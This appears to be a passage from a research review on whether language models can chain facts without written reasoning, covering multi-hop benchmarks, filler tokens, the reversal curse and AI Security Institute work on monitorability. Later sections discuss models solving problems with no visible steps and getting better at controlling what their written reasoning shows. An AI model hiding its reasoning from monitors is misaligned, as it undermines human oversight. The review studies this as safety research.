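Balesni and colleagues conclude that a model can combine two separately learned facts as long as one of them comes from pretraining, but their experiment supports this only when the pretrained fact comes second. They did not test the reverse order, in which a model would learn an invented fact about a real person, such as the name of Martin Odersky's dog, and then have to name the dog of the man who created Scala. Based on the small-model results, it should mostly fail, so this would be a simple test of whether the explanation carries over to large models.

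The models also succeeded in two easier settings. In one, both invented facts always appeared in the same training document. As the researchers point out, "Russ" then helps predict "Showing" directly, so the model may not need Hay. In the other, an untrained model received the facts in the prompt among ten unrelated sets. The model must still combine them, but attention can fetch both from the text, so the model doesn't need to recall either from its weights.

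### Two and three hops in recent models

By the end of 2025, the best models could answer many questions that require chaining real facts without writing out their reasoning. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) uses questions that link facts through numbers, so that no text is likely to contain the whole chain. In one question, the model must give the day of the month on which a winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature was born, where the prize year is 1900 plus the atomic number of lanthanum. Lanthanum is element 57, Albert Camus won the prize in 1957, and Camus was born on 7 November, so the answer is 7. Always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%.

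The table shows the models' accuracy when they had to answer immediately, with and without filler tokens (the numbers from 1 to 300) after the question.

| Model | Filler tokens | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | No | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | 60% | 34% |
| Opus 4 | No | 17% | 5% |
| Opus 4 | Yes | 31% | 7% |

GPT-4, from 2023, answered 9.7% of two-hop questions and 3.9% of three-hop questions correctly. Every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions.

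The Gemini figures are somewhat uncertain. Greenblatt could not switch off that model's reasoning, and instead started its answer for it and counted any response that came with reasoning as wrong. If the service relaying the responses sometimes left the reasoning out, the scores would be too high. Greenblatt puts the chance that this seriously inflated them at slightly under 10%, partly because the model did so badly on four-hop questions.

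These are large improvements, but the gap is still wide. Opus 4.5, a later model that did slightly worse than Opus 4 on direct answers, got 99.7% of the single facts right and 96.8% of the chains when it could reason in writing. Without written steps, it failed more than two thirds of the two-hop questions, even though it could recall the facts and interpret the questions.

Chained lookups are also much harder than parallel ones. Greenblatt tested questions that add two independent facts, such as uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death. A harder version asks which element's atomic number equals a sum of this kind, which adds a lookup at the end.

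| Model | Sum of two facts | Element with that number |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.0% | 36.0% |
| Opus 4.5 | 85.7% | 7.3% |

Opus 4.5 can nearly always name an element from its atomic number when the number is in the question, but almost never when it has to produce the number internally. Small transformers showed the same pattern with comparisons and chains. The two sets of questions differ slightly, since the harder set uses no atomic numbers as starting facts, but that can hardly explain the drop in accuracy from 86% to 7%.

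### Too few layers or the wrong access

A model might fail on longer chains of reasoning because it runs out of layers, or because it can't use an intermediate result to look up a fact when that result exists only in its hidden states. Greenblatt's results give some evidence about both explanations.

If Gemini 3 Pro made each link between two lookups with a probability of 60%, as it did on two-hop questions, it would answer 0.6² = 36% of three-hop questions and 0.6³ = 22% of four-hop ones. It actually answered 34% of three-hop questions, but was near chance on four-hop ones. Such a sudden drop would be expected if the model ran out of layers, as Yao, Du and colleagues' small models did. It could also mean that the four-hop questions rely on more obscure facts.

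In another test, Greenblatt put tables of all the relevant facts into Opus 4.5's prompt. When the prompt repeated the problem and the tables, the model correctly answered all of the two-hop and three-hop questions and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. So it has enough layers for four lookups when it can match text in the prompt. Finding a fact in the weights may take more layers than finding it in a table, but for this model at least, retrieving stored facts seems to be a bigger obstacle than having too few layers.

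The reason filler tokens help is less clear. Like pause tokens, they can't give the model more depth. They may let it attempt the same lookup at many positions, which would make each lookup more reliable. How well known the facts are also matters, since Opus 4's score with filler tokens rose from 31% to 52% when the two-hop questions were about better-known facts. Gemini's score fell from 60% to 53% on the same questions, which Greenblatt could not fully explain.

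### Written reasoning about newly learned facts

If the obstacle is access to learned facts, writing them out should remove it, because the model can then read them as text. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, tested whether a large model can learn to do this for facts it has never practised reasoning about. They fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on 7,140 documents about invented categories. With real categories, the documents might state that dogs are mammals and that mammals are warm-blooded, but not that dogs are warm-blooded. They then gave the model a few examples of useful reasoning, such as recalling related facts and checking a proposed answer, and used reinforcement learning on 974 prompts to reward correct answers. The model also learned a second set of 7,140 documents about other categories, but received no reasoning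 training on them.

For comparison, they trained a model on the first set plus extra documents that spelled out its implications (data augmentation). This model also had reinforcement learning but answered directly. On the first set, written reasoning did much better than augmentation on questions that required chaining facts, and on questions like the one about dogs it came close to a model with all the documents in its prompt. On the second set, written reasoning did about as well as on the first, while augmentation was no better than plain fine-tuning.

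The model trained with augmentation seems to have stored particular conclusions, while the reasoning model learned a procedure it could apply to other facts. The shift was fairly small, because the second set had the same structure as the first and changed the properties of five of every seven categories. The researchers did not try to internalize the reasoning afterwards, so the result shows that written steps transfer, but it does not show that a hidden version of the same procedure would fail.

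Written reasoning helped much less with pure reversals. A model that has learned "Bob's wife is Carol" may be unable to say whose wife Carol is, because it has learned the association only from Bob to Carol, a failure known as the reversal curse. Chaudhry and colleagues tested this with invented celebrities. They trained the model to give each celebrity's description from the name, then asked it for the name from the description. The model failed even with 16 attempts when it answered without reasoning. When it reasoned, it proposed one name after another, recalled each description and stopped when one seemed to match.

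This worked some of the time, but accuracy on a single attempt was low, and well below that of a model with the facts in its prompt. The model has to generate the right name before it can check it, and its checks were unreliable. The argument for written steps depends on each step being an operation the model has already learned. There is no such operation for a pure reversal, so the model has to search through the names. Written reasoning was far more successful when the model could also reach the answer through other facts it had learned in the right direction.

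### Hard problems without visible reasoning

The newest models can also do a lot of mathematics without writing it down. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make it possible to oversee AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

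One of these properties is how much a model needs to write to solve a problem. The researchers rated mathematics problems by how long a strong competition student would need to solve them. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes without writing out any steps. The earlier models had solved problems rated at no more than about 6 minutes.

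Pachocki and colleagues, who link this ability to how well the base model predicts text, measure prediction by perplexity. For a text of N tokens it is

exp(−(1/N) × the sum of log P(token | the tokens before it))

A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. A lower value means better prediction. The same study found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can make models better at controlling what their written reasoning shows.

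draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence for the same link and argues that better perplexity consistently brings more hidden ability. This is plausible, because ordinary text often skips steps, and a model that predicts the next word well must sometimes work them out in one pass. But models with lower perplexity are usually also larger and trained on more text. Their improvement could come from more layers, from better use of those layers or from having seen more combinations, and a correlation with perplexity doesn't separate these.

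Architecture also complicates the comparison, since draganover cites a news report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. If so, some of its lead over earlier models may come from running its layers more than once. This would matter for generalization, because looping allowed small transformers to combine held-back facts. The mathematics test can't show whether looping does the same in Astra, because it measures how hard a problem the model can solve, not whether it can use a stored fact in a new position.

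### What unknown training data leave open

Greater hidden ability is therefore not yet evidence that hidden reasoning generalizes as well as written reasoning. When a model is trained on facts about an invented world, researchers know whether each fact appeared in combination with others or only on its own. They don't know this for a frontier model, so a correct answer could have several explanations. The full chain of facts in the lanthanum question almost certainly never appeared in the model's training data. But any short biography of Camus gives both his birthday and the year of his Nobel Prize, so the model may have learned to go straight from "literature, 1957" to 7 November. Even if it does identify Camus first, its training data probably contained many examples in which he linked other facts.

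Greenblatt's success rates are thus closest to an in-distribution test. They show that models can combine familiar facts in new ways, as small transformers could after enough training, but not whether models can do the same with a fact they have read only as a plain statement. Yang and colleagues exclude memorized answers by removing questions whose first entity and answer appear together, but their test has the same limitation, because each fact may still have appeared in other combinations.

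Mathematics poses a similar difficulty. Competition problems often reuse known techniques, and a model that recognizes the technique may need far fewer steps than a student who has to find it, so a problem that takes a student 40 minutes doesn't necessarily contain 40 minutes of dependent steps. A higher score also doesn't show whether the model could solve problems unlike those in its training data, because determining that requires knowing what the data were.

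Invented facts solve this problem but create another, because models learn them in a short round of fine-tuning. Balesni and colleagues warn that this artificial set-up may cause the failures in such experiments. But they also note that the reversal curse affects facts from both pretraining and fine-tuning, which suggests that models store the two in similar ways. A developer could avoid the difficulty by mixing invented facts into a large model's pretraining text, some in combinations and some only alone, and testing the model on both.

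Not knowing a model's training data matters less when the model reasons in writing, because its recall of single facts is easy to test and predicts well how accurately it can combine them. If Opus 4.5 recalled each fact with 99.7% accuracy and made no other mistakes, it would answer about 99% of Greenblatt's chains correctly. With written reasoning, it answered 96.8% correctly. Recall of single facts predicts very little about direct answers, and there are far too many combinations of facts to test one by one.
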